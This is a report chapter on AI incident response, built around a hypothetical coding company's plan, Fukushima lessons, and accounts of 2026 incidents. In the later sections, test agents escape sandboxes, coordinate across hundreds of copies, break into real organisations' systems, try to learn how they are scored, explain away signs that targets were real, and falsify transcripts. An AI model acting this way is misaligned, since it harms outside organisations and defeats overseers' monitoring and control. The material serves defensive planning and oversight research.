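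OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely mainly on capability triggers. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), credits all three companies with clear internal triggers for stricter safeguards, named decision-makers and firm commitments to hold back a model that lacks those safeguards. But the triggers are divided by type of hazard, and Mengesha found none for incidents that cross or fall between these categories, such as a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself. The live alarm for training runs that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 is closer to an incident plan because it would set off a pause.

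It is often unclear who would make the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or have a veto. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do.

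The totals are low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding standard, and a company's private procedures may be better than its published ones. The finding about decision rights is more useful than the scores, because uncertainty over who has the authority to stop a system delays the response.

For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 security specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The specialists apparently see them as a cheap improvement that would not solve the biggest problems. Some of the report's authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

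### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A developer may also have a legal duty to report an incident. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare Chinese rules with those in the European Union, California and New York, and give these deadlines:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
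| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Less urgent cases have longer deadlines. The EU Code allows 10 days after a death and 15 days for most other serious harm, and SB 53 allows 15 days for critical safety incidents that pose no imminent danger. SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws apply only to large developers. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

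The company's lawyers would have to decide which of these rules covers a break-in at a supplier. It could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. An agent that changed a few invoices would probably not trigger California's 24-hour rule, but one that altered a hospital's medication records might. The deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of the incident, so somebody should record the time of the first alert.

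These legal deadlines are all too long to guide when the company should call the supplier, because they allow days and the engineers expect lasting damage within 20 minutes. The company may also have to send its first report before it understands what happened. The Code makes this a little easier because a report under it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, updated in September 2025, define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and set out measures for preparation, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers' safety frameworks fit the first two phases. They liken their interest in such frameworks to being more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. A developer that has only a framework therefore still needs a plan for response and recovery.

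### Exercises

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an incident in stages and the participants say what they would do. This can show whether they agree on who decides, whether they have the information they need and whether the contact list is correct. The coding company might find that its engineer believes she needs a director's approval, or that the supplier's emergency number reaches an unstaffed sales office. It could count the decisions that had no owner and the contacts that failed, fix them, and repeat the exercise.

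A tabletop exercise cannot show that the cut-off works or how long staff would take to respond at 3 a.m., so the company also needs live drills. Its 59 staged logins tested the log check and the automatic cut-off, but not the staff, who would have to act if both cut-offs failed. The company should therefore also wake the on-call engineer occasionally without warning.

The facilitator can test the symptom-based part of the plan with a false lead. Suppose the logs stop and a participant mentions that the logging server has been unreliable all week. If the engineer spends ten minutes checking the server before closing the agents' connections, the team has gone back to waiting for a diagnosis.

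Public exercises have focused on how organisations share information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies in 2024. It drew on them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on what organisations should tell one another about such incidents.

### Coordination between organisations

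Mengesha argues that AI safety policies focus mostly on prevention and neglect how organisations would work together if prevention failed. A developer can decide alone whether to release a model, but it would need help to contain some incidents because cloud providers, suppliers, infrastructure operators and governments may each control part of the response. Without preparation, they would start working out how to coordinate only after the crisis had begun.

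Separate plans can also conflict, even when each is sensible on its own. If the coding company's cloud provider noticed the attack first, it might delete the agents' machines to protect its other customers. The supplier would then lose the best record of what the agent had changed.

Mengesha points to older fields that assign such duties in advance. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of certain disease outbreaks within set times, and nuclear operators use a shared scale to describe incidents. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Independent experts would write the scenarios, and developers, cloud providers and others would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Organisations with good plans might receive benefits such as access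 to public computing power, and those that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond.

Mengesha acknowledges several obstacles to the proposal: companies like to keep their options open, each pays for its own preparation while everyone shares the benefit, and false alarms would create pressure to loosen the triggers. A detailed response plan is also useful to an attacker, so the authority would have to restrict access to the filings. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI. The coding company can get part of the benefit now by exchanging a one-page plan with its main suppliers and its cloud provider.

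### A one-page plan for an unauthorised outside action

The company's plan starts when any of these happens:

- An agent logs in to an outside system that has nothing to do with its task.
- Outgoing traffic from the agents exceeds three times its usual level for that hour.
- Logs from the gateway or any agent stop arriving for two minutes.
- An outside organisation reports activity that it didn't expect.

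The times run from the first alert, because nobody will know yet when the login took place.

| Time after the alert | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 minutes | Automatic cut-offs | Close all 1,000 agents' outside connections and make the shared repository read-only |
| 5 minutes | Paging system | Call a second engineer if the first has not answered |
| On answering, within 20 minutes at most | Engineer on call | Check the actual traffic at the gateway; if any continues, disconnect the gateway from the internet |
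| Within 30 minutes | Incident lead | Phone the supplier, say that the cause is unknown, and ask it to block the account and keep its records |
| Within 1 hour | Security team | Save the logs and copies of the agents' machines before anyone repairs or deletes anything |
| Within 4 hours | Lawyer on call | Decide which reporting duties apply, counting from the first alert |
| When the restart conditions are met | Incident lead and head of security | Reopen connections for 10 agents, then 100, then all of them |

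In the drills, the log check took up to 5 minutes to detect a login. The cut-off takes 3 more minutes, so the agent's access ends within 8 minutes of the login, inside the ten-minute limit. When the alert comes from the supplier instead, the limit has probably already passed and the plan can only prevent further damage.

Closing every agent's outside connections is the action that still works if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose that the engineer believes a single agent has misused a password:

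| What has really happened | Effect of blocking that password | Effect of closing all outside connections |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has misused the password | May leave its open session running | Ends the session |
| Several agents have read the shared note and found other passwords | Stops only some of them | Stops all of them |
| An attacker is controlling agents through a web page | Leaves the attacker in control | Cuts the attacker off |
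| An intruder is copying the model's weights out through the gateway | None | Stops the copying |
| The logging server has broken and the agents are fine | Little | Delays some work |

The delay in the last row is small. The agents carry out about 4,000 tasks a day that involve an outside system. If they spread these over eight hours, a half-hour stop delays about 250 tasks:

4,000 × 0.5/8 = 250

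The other four-fifths of their work can mostly continue, although the agents can't save changes to the shared repository. The company could tolerate several false alarms a month at this level of disruption, so it's easier to tell engineers not to wait for proof.

The action does not stop an intruder whose route bypasses the gateway, and it cannot cancel changes that the supplier's system has already accepted. It could also interrupt an agent halfway through a legitimate update and leave the supplier's records inconsistent. These are further reasons to phone the supplier early, even when the alarm looks false.

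Before restarting the agents, the company must replace the exposed passwords, test both cut-offs and remove the note from the shared repository. If the note is still there, the first ten agents could read it and repeat the break-in, so they should run for a day, with somebody watching their outside logins, before the company reconnects the next group.

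## Reactor accidents outside the design basis

The coding company's response plan allows for a wrong diagnosis, but it assumes that the cut-offs, the gateway and the paging system keep working through whatever starts the incident. Operators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan lost most of the equivalent systems at once on March 11, 2011, when a tsunami flooded the site. Three of the six reactors melted down. The plant had a design basis, accident procedures and probabilistic risk studies, but none of them covered this accident.

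### A 3-metre design flood and a 15-metre wave

The tsunami followed a magnitude 9.0 earthquake that had cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and emergency generators took over. According to the IAEA's report on the accident, the ground shook harder than the designers had expected, but there was no sign of notable damage to safety equipment, because the designers had left large margins for earthquakes.

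The plant's designers had left no comparable margin for floods. They based the design tsunami height on the tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake, which had reached 3.1 metres at a port in the same prefecture. They had no records of tsunamis that began close to the site, and took this as support for the 3.1-metre figure. The wave that flooded the plant in 2011 was about 15 metres high.

TEPCO, the plant's operator, had seen larger estimates. In 2009 it calculated a tsunami height of 6.1 metres and raised the motors of some cooling pumps, but did nothing to keep water away from the emergency generators. The standard Japanese method behind such estimates assumed that no tsunami would start directly offshore from the plant. Between 2007 and 2009 TEPCO also tried a newer model that placed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake there, which produced a wave of around 15 metres. The company and the regulator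 decided that the matter needed more study, which was still under way in March 2011. TEPCO had taken no interim precautions in response to the new figure, and the regulator had not demanded any.

There had been other warnings. In 1991 a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked water into the room that housed the reactor's emergency power system. Floods also reached parts of nuclear plants in France in 1999 and India in 2004, and a reactor building at another TEPCO plant in 2007.

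### How one flood disabled several safeguards

Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, several levels of protection that are each intended to work if the one before fails. At Fukushima the emergency generators and the electrical switchgear were in basements. The flood disabled nearly all the generators, most of the batteries for instruments and controls, and the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling. The equipment for normal operation, recovering from disturbances and controlling accidents therefore failed together.

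The last-resort measures needed power as well. At Unit 1 the staff prepared to inject water with low-pressure equipment such as fire engines, but the pressure inside the reactor was too high. The valves that could have lowered it needed electricity and compressed air. The staff first injected water about 12 hours after the tsunami, when much of the fuel was already damaged.

The IAEA's estimates show how much the outcome depended on what survived:

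| Unit | Cooling after the tsunami | Start of core damage or melting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apparently none | 4–5 hours after the tsunami |
| 2 | Steam-driven pump, for about 68 hours | About 76 hours |
| 3 | Steam-driven pumps, for about a day and a half | About 43 hours |
| 5 and 6 | One surviving diesel generator | None |

Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but its building exploded because hydrogen from Unit 3 had entered through a shared ventilation system.

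### Missing hazards, undersized hazards and shared weaknesses

TEPCO's risk studies did not include flooding or a long loss of power, and its accident plans assumed that only one reactor would have an accident at a time. The IAEA notes that such plans were typical internationally, so comparing TEPCO's plans with those of similar plants might not have revealed what they left out.

The list included a tsunami, but one a fifth as high as the tsunami that struck. A reviewer who checked only whether the list was complete would have missed this error. To find it, the reviewer would have had to question the assumed height and the records behind it.

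The third mistake was to count safeguards as independent when the same water could reach them all. Some invented figures show why this matters so much. Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in ten years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years:

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

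Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the grid connection and disables both generators. The plant then loses all power about 100 times as often as first calculated. A third generator in the same basement would hardly help. If the company put that generator on a hill instead, and it also failed one time in 100, a flood would cause a total loss of power only once in 100,000 years.

### Whether a risk assessment would have caught it

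Probabilistic analysts can examine accidents beyond the design basis. Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011) count this among the method's strengths in *Enhancing Reactor Safety in the 21st Century*, the report of an NRC task force set up after the accident. An analyst who asked what would happen if water entered Fukushima's basements would have found, without having to forecast the wave correctly, that the generators and switchgear would fail together. The 1991 leak had already pointed to this weakness.

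TEPCO had been doing probabilistic assessments since the early 1990s, but it left out floods and fires and made optimistic assumptions about what operators could do in an accident. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations partly explains these omissions in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). The committee reported that earthquakes were the only external hazard with an established probabilistic method, and that Japan's plans for severe accidents covered only events that began inside the plant.

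Even an analyst who included tsunamis would have struggled to estimate their frequency. Suppose that the local records covered 400 years and contained no such wave. By the same arithmetic as for clean AI trials, the analyst could exclude, with 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above about once in 130 years:

3/400 ≈ 1/133

An analyst would need about 30,000 years of records to rule out a frequency above once in 10,000 years. Geological evidence can make up for some of the missing records, but it has to be interpreted. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible, even though Chile and Alaska had both had earthquakes of about that size in the 1960s. An assessment based on their judgement could easily have given the flood a reassuringly low frequency.

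Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had raised the problem of completeness long before. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's general method but found that it had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group also pointed out that nobody can prove that a set of event trees and fault trees includes every route to an accident. Analysts can only try to show that the routes they omitted contribute little to the risk. The study had, however, drawn attention to small leaks and human error, which both played a part in the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

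A risk assessment that included flooding would probably have exposed the shared weakness at Fukushima, but it might well have ranked the flood too low for anyone to act. TEPCO already had a calculation that put the flood at roughly the right height and did not act on it, so better analysis alone may not have been enough.

### The dispute over extending the design basis

Miller and colleagues described the American rules as a "patchwork". The NRC had strict requirements for design basis accidents and separate rules for a few worse ones, and it relied on voluntary industry measures for the most severe. This system had grown as problems came up. NRC inspectors paid little attention to the voluntary measures because there were no requirements to inspect against. The task force thought a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that the plants could safely keep running. But it considered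 the NRC's approach incomplete without a strong programme for dealing with the unexpected, and proposed a new category of "extended design-basis" requirements.

The choice of a design event can also be arbitrary. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the ‘Design-Basis Event’* gives the example of New Orleans, where the planner of the flood defences excluded some historic hurricanes as outliers. It adds that people who live behind a levee built for a "100-year storm" tend to think they are safe for a century. The chance of such a storm is 1 percent in any given year, or about 26 percent over 30 years.

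The objection to extending the design basis is that there is no obvious place to stop. If a wall is built for a 15-metre wave, someone can still ask about a 20-metre one. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations called for preparations against disasters that could cause serious damage over a wide area, regardless of how probable they are. Taken literally, this gives a designer no limit. Money and engineers' time spent on remote accidents also can't be spent on likelier ones, which is why the NRC had usually required protection beyond the design basis only when it substantially improved safety at a justifiable cost.

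The task force's report supports part of this objection. After Three Mile Island, the NRC introduced about 120 actions per plant. It had not examined some of its measures systematically, and it later removed them because they brought little benefit. The ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Is the NRC on target with its call to redefine nuclear safety?* (2011) pointed out that the task force wanted sweeping changes while conceding that much of the information about Fukushima was unavailable or unreliable. The industry and the regulator agreed that some changes were needed but, ANS reported, disagreed about their extent and timing.

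The cost objection is stronger against adding named accidents to the list one at a time than against measures that help in many accidents at once, including accidents nobody has described.

### Preparing for an unnamed accident

For design extension conditions, the designer can start from a lost function instead of a cause. For example, the designer assumes that the plant has lost all alternating-current power, whether from a tsunami, a storm or sabotage, and works out how long the fuel stays safe and what could restore cooling.

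Best-estimate methods suit both this work and response plans. The pump at Unit 2 was designed to run for at least four hours and ran for 68. A planner who assumed it would stop after four would have treated Units 1 and 2 as about equally urgent, although Unit 1 needed water days earlier. But nobody could have relied on the pump running for 68 hours, so a realistic plan also has to include a way for staff to check whether it is still working.

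To check for cliff-edge effects, analysts raise a hazard beyond its design level until the plant's condition suddenly gets much worse. The main buildings of Units 1–4 stood about 10 metres above sea level. A 9-metre wave would have swamped the seawater pumps on the shore, but a wave a few metres higher could also flood the basements and disable nearly everything. An analyst can find this threshold without knowing how often such waves occur. The company can then raise the threshold by building a higher wall, or limit the damage above it with watertight doors and a generator on higher ground. After the accident, several countries ran "stress tests" that reassessed their plants against extreme natural hazards.

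Portable equipment is useful after many kinds of accident. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing power and normal cooling at every reactor on a site. The industry's programme for this, FLEX, has three stages. Staff first use whatever installed equipment still works, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators, which the plant stores where the same hazard should not destroy them. Finally, national centres in Memphis and Phoenix send more equipment, which they aim to deliver within 24 hours. Standard fittings let one plant use another's pumps.

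A delivery after 24 hours would have come far too late for Unit 1, so the first two stages matter most. The fire engines at Fukushima show that a pump is useless if staff cannot lower the pressure in the reactor. Staff also need practice. At Unit 3, operators switched off a working pump before they had a replacement ready, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. At the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, where some remaining outside power made conditions easier, staff generally checked that the replacement worked before they switched.

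A designer can show that an accident is practically eliminated by removing something without which it is physically impossible. Hydrogen, for example, cannot burn without oxygen. The containments at Fukushima were filled with nitrogen, and no hydrogen exploded inside them, even though nobody had foreseen the accident that produced it. But hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings, which contained ordinary air, and exploded there. A designer who claims that an accident is physically impossible therefore has to state where the claim applies. Claiming only that the accident is extremely unlikely is weaker, because that claim depends on the same incomplete lists and short records as any other risk estimate.

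### What could carry over to AI

The hypothetical coding company can also start its planning from a lost function. It could assume that nobody can log in and that all logging has stopped, then ask how it would stop the agents. Its two automatic cut-offs may both rely on the company's network, but a separate switch that cuts the electricity to the agents' machines would work whether the cause was a stolen password, a hidden instruction or something new. The switch must not depend on software the agents can change, and if a cloud provider owns the machines, the provider has to operate the switch.

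The company could also make stopping the default, for example by having the agents' permissions expire every five minutes unless a separate system renews them. If that system failed, the agents would stop. By contrast, the relief valves at Unit 1 could not open without power. Stopping is more effective for an agent than for a reactor, whose fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown.

Cliff-edge checks also apply to AI incident planning. Suppose one staff member can check 60 alerts an hour. At 50 alerts an hour, there is no lasting backlog. At 70, the backlog grows by 10 every hour, and after eight hours a new alert waits 80 minutes. The company can find that threshold by increasing the number of alerts in a drill, without predicting what would cause the alerts.

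Estimates of the time available to respond are much harder to apply to AI. A reactor contains a fixed amount of fuel, and engineers know how quickly its heat declines after shutdown, so they can calculate how many hours the staff have. Even at Unit 1, they had four or five. No similar law limits how quickly 1,000 agents can share a password or start more copies of themselves, so help that arrives the next day may be useless. Unlike a tsunami, an attacker or an agent might also look for a way around the defenses.

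Developers can build some physical limits of their own. If the model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the only connection out of the building carries 10 megabits per second, copying them out takes about nine days:

8,000,000 megabits ÷ 10 megabits per second = 800,000 seconds

That gives the security team time to notice a theft, but no extra time to stop an agent from deleting a supplier's database, because the delete command is only a few bytes long.

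## AI incidents of 2026 and the revision of the scenario set

In the summer of 2026, events tested AI developers' scenario sets much as the tsunami had tested Fukushima's. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its models had also attacked real organisations. In both cases, the harm came from the companies' own tests of how dangerous their models were.

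### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

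METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They believed the scoring software would check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. An analyst who considered only scenarios in which the agent gains something would therefore have missed this one.

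Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had earlier warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
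| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to the test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that somebody had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted cyber tests on July 7 |
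| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
| July 23–25 | The investigation continued | OpenAI shut down the model's family, then all related training and use |

On July 29 OpenAI found one more version from the same family still running. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

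### Anthropic's search of its test records

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its own cyber tests and began to review them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

All six runs were exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional company's network. An outside partner had built the environment. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

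In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then identified the company as real and stopped. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

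In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. The first search had missed the records that contained it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 3,000 such tests would have had only a 12 percent chance of seeing a break-in. The rate is rough because four of the six runs came from the same exercise, but it shows why a few thousand tests without a break-in would have been weak evidence.

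Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour, because the models had said they were in a simulation. To check this, its researchers reran parts of the incidents with the evidence altered. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless. When the researchers reran the incident in which the research model had stopped, it usually kept attacking. Its earlier decision to stop may have been luck, so a safety case should not count it as a safeguard.

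Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case, which AISI had reported on August 4. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### What the developers had and had not foreseen

A scenario set can fail in three ways. If it omits a failure that occurs, the developer needs to add an entry. If it lists the failure but for another stage or scale, such as release instead of testing or one agent instead of hundreds, the developer needs a new analysis. If the analysis relied on a safeguard that was absent, the developer needs to put the safeguard in place.

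OpenAI's framework already tracked cyber capability, so the company expected a model might be able to break into other organisations' systems. But it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works, did not cover the tests in which the attack began. This part of the failure had been listed, but for another stage. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be a little generous, because the company has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

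OpenAI had also considered that an agent might try to leave its sandbox, but had tested the sandbox against a weaker opponent than the sandbox later faced. Similarly, the Fukushima plant was designed to withstand a flood, but a smaller one than occurred.

The cooperation among hundreds of agents is the best candidate for a failure that nobody had listed. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. However, its engineers had meant to keep most agents apart, and the published documents don't show whether they foresaw the danger or only wanted each test result to be independent.

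At Anthropic, the clearest failure was that the test environments were not sealed. The company had intended them to be, and it believes that sealing them would have prevented the incidents. It had relied largely on this one safeguard. The capability thresholds in its 2025 policy provided no backup, because none of them covered a break-in during a test.

Anthropic had also planned for harmful behaviour by its internal coding agents, and it described how it monitored them in an April risk update. But it generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests had run. Its pre-release tests had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

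| What went wrong | How the developer had treated it |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission | Possibly unlisted; the documents do not settle it |
| OpenAI's monitors did not cover the cyber tests | Listed for another stage |
| OpenAI's agents escaped from a tested sandbox | Listed for another scale |
| Anthropic's test environments had internet access | Listed, but the safeguard was absent |
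| Anthropic's models explained away signs that their targets were real | Listed at a milder level, but not tested in this situation |
| Mythos 5 misused the internet access that AISI had given it | Anthropic's brief account does not settle it |

The result depends on how broadly the list is worded. The coding company's existing entry, "An agent acts on an outside system without authorisation", would cover every incident in the table. But an entry helps only if it leads to an analysis and a safeguard that apply when the failure happens. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically, so many may have no entry to judge.

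The two companies' incidents also share a more specific cause, which is that agents could not finish their tasks by permitted means. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks with no legitimate solution, and some of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere because they could not reach their intended target. The invented coding company can add this cause to its list as an initiating event. It could occur during a test, or in ordinary work when an agent lacks permission to open a file. The company also extends its outside-system scenario from internal use to testing, where it sometimes switches off the agent's safeguards.

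### Conditions that reopen the safety case

In 2024 researchers proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which a developer keeps revising while the system is in use. Developers have since adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI argues in its technical report that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, and it applies this idea in break-out exercises with its own models. Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. Neither company specifies in these announcements which claim in a safety case a failed check would suspend.

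The coding company answers that question in advance. Its conditions, like all its figures, are invented:

| Condition | What the company does until it has finished the review |
|---|---|
| The model, its tools or its permissions change | Keeps using the previous version |
| A safeguard that the case relies on fails a test | Closes the agents' outside connections |
| The gateway blocks more than 15 unauthorised attempts in a month | Requires a person to approve each outside connection |
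| Another developer reports an incident that the company's safeguards might not have stopped | Suspends the activity in which it happened |
| A year passes without a review | Allows no new uses of the agents |

The number 15 comes from the risk model, whose middle attempt rate implies about 8 blocked attempts a month. If the attempts are independent, a month's count would exceed 15 by chance only about once in ten years. A higher count is therefore good evidence against the risk model, because it suggests that the assumed rate is too low or that the attempts are not independent.

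The second column matters as much as the first, because without it the agents would keep operating as before while a committee discussed whether the safety case still held.

OpenAI has adopted a similar default for its most severe alerts. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on June 27 and the alert had counted as severe, the test would probably have stopped, because staff had traced the alert to something real. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, so the whole process could take an hour. That might have been soon enough to limit the spread of the message board, which took a few hours to attract its first 50 agents, but it would be far too slow for an agent that is deleting a database.

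Some of the new rules depend on a model's capability. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that played a smaller part in the attack. For models of the Astra class, the rule also covers all other use with tools. Such a rule takes effect without a separate decision. But developers test a model to find out what it can do, so they may have to choose the safeguards for a test before they have its result. A cautious developer would assume that an untested model is at least as capable as its strongest predecessor.

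### Near-miss reports

Before July 11, OpenAI had three chances to recognise a near miss, and different people handled them. A single log would have helped only if someone responsible for the scenario set had read it. That person would have seen a message board in May, another in June, and a compromised service in July.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

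Anthropic acted on one early sign in February, when it noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards, threw away three days of training and changed the tasks. But a log is useful only if its readers take it seriously. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

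The incidents suggest two further rules for the coding company's log. First, the log should not rely only on records that an agent can change. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, although only on a small scale. Second, the company should rerun a near miss before recording why it ended well. Suppose an agent opens the file that contains the old password, then closes it and asks for help. The company restarts the agent 100 times on a copy of the system, from the moment it opened the file, and the agent uses the password in 60 of the runs. The company should record the near miss as "stopped by chance" and delete the password.

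### Outsiders and unlisted pathways

People have trouble seeing what is missing from a list they wrote. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming found several routes to harm that it had not mentioned. The terms under which outside reviewers work affect what they can find.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. The investigators read about 1,300 very long transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned fixes. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers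 transcripts outside the incident dates and lets employees share confidential information.

Both investigations start from something that has already gone wrong. To look for pathways that nobody has listed, the coding company should bring in outsiders earlier and describe the system to them before showing them its five scenarios. Otherwise the outsiders will probably spend their time improving those five. They should also be free to examine the company's partners, since Anthropic's incidents began in an environment that another organisation had built.

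### A register of defeaters

Most of what outsiders and near misses produce is doubt about a particular claim. The company should record each doubt as a defeater, along with the claim that it threatens, the evidence, the person responsible and the date by which that person must resolve it. For example:

*Claim: agents under test cannot reach the internet. Defeater: the environment's settings may differ from the design. Evidence: Anthropic's incidents. Action: try to connect from inside the environment before every test. Until then: no tests with safeguards off.*

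The company should keep resolved defeaters in the register, because a later change can revive them. It should also keep judgements it has abandoned. A reader who knew only Anthropic's July explanation would have concentrated on repairing the test environments, but under the September explanation Anthropic also needs to change how it trains its models.

Barrett and colleagues worked through a similar register for their fictional robotics company, challenging the claim that it could take its coding agent out of service in time. The agent might do harm between detection and response, it might become more capable while the claim was still supposed to hold, and some of its code might already be in products that customers had bought. The coding company's ten-minute limit addresses only the first problem. Barrett and colleagues also list what decision-makers do not understand, which would be a natural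 place to record that nobody knows why an agent behaved as it did.

### Estimating the share of new kinds of failure

No register can show how many kinds of failure are still missing, but an incident log gives a rough indication. Suppose the coding company has recorded 40 incidents and sorted them by kind, and that 6 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet seen:

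kinds seen exactly once ÷ incidents recorded = 6/40 = 15%

To see why, we can pick one of the 40 incidents at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. The chance that none of the other 39 resembles it is 6 in 40. The company is in nearly the same position with its next incident.

The algebra is short. Suppose that a certain kind of failure makes up a share p of all incidents. The chance that it appears exactly once among N incidents is

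N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

The chance that it is absent from the first N − 1 incidents and then turns up in the next one is

p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

For every kind of failure, whatever its share, the second expression is the first divided by N, so the same is true of the expressions' totals over all kinds. The company can therefore estimate how often unseen kinds will occur without knowing what they are or how many exist.

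With only 40 incidents, the estimate is rough. The company could easily have recorded 3 or 10 one-off incidents instead of 6, which would have given 7.5 or 25 percent. The estimate also depends on how the incidents are sorted. If a colleague decides that three of the six are variants of a common failure, it falls to 7.5 percent even though the system has not changed.

The rule also requires independent incidents. Suppose one of the six was a coordinated attack by 700 agents, and the company logs each agent separately. It now has 739 incidents, of which 5 are the only one of their kind:

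5/739 ≈ 0.7%

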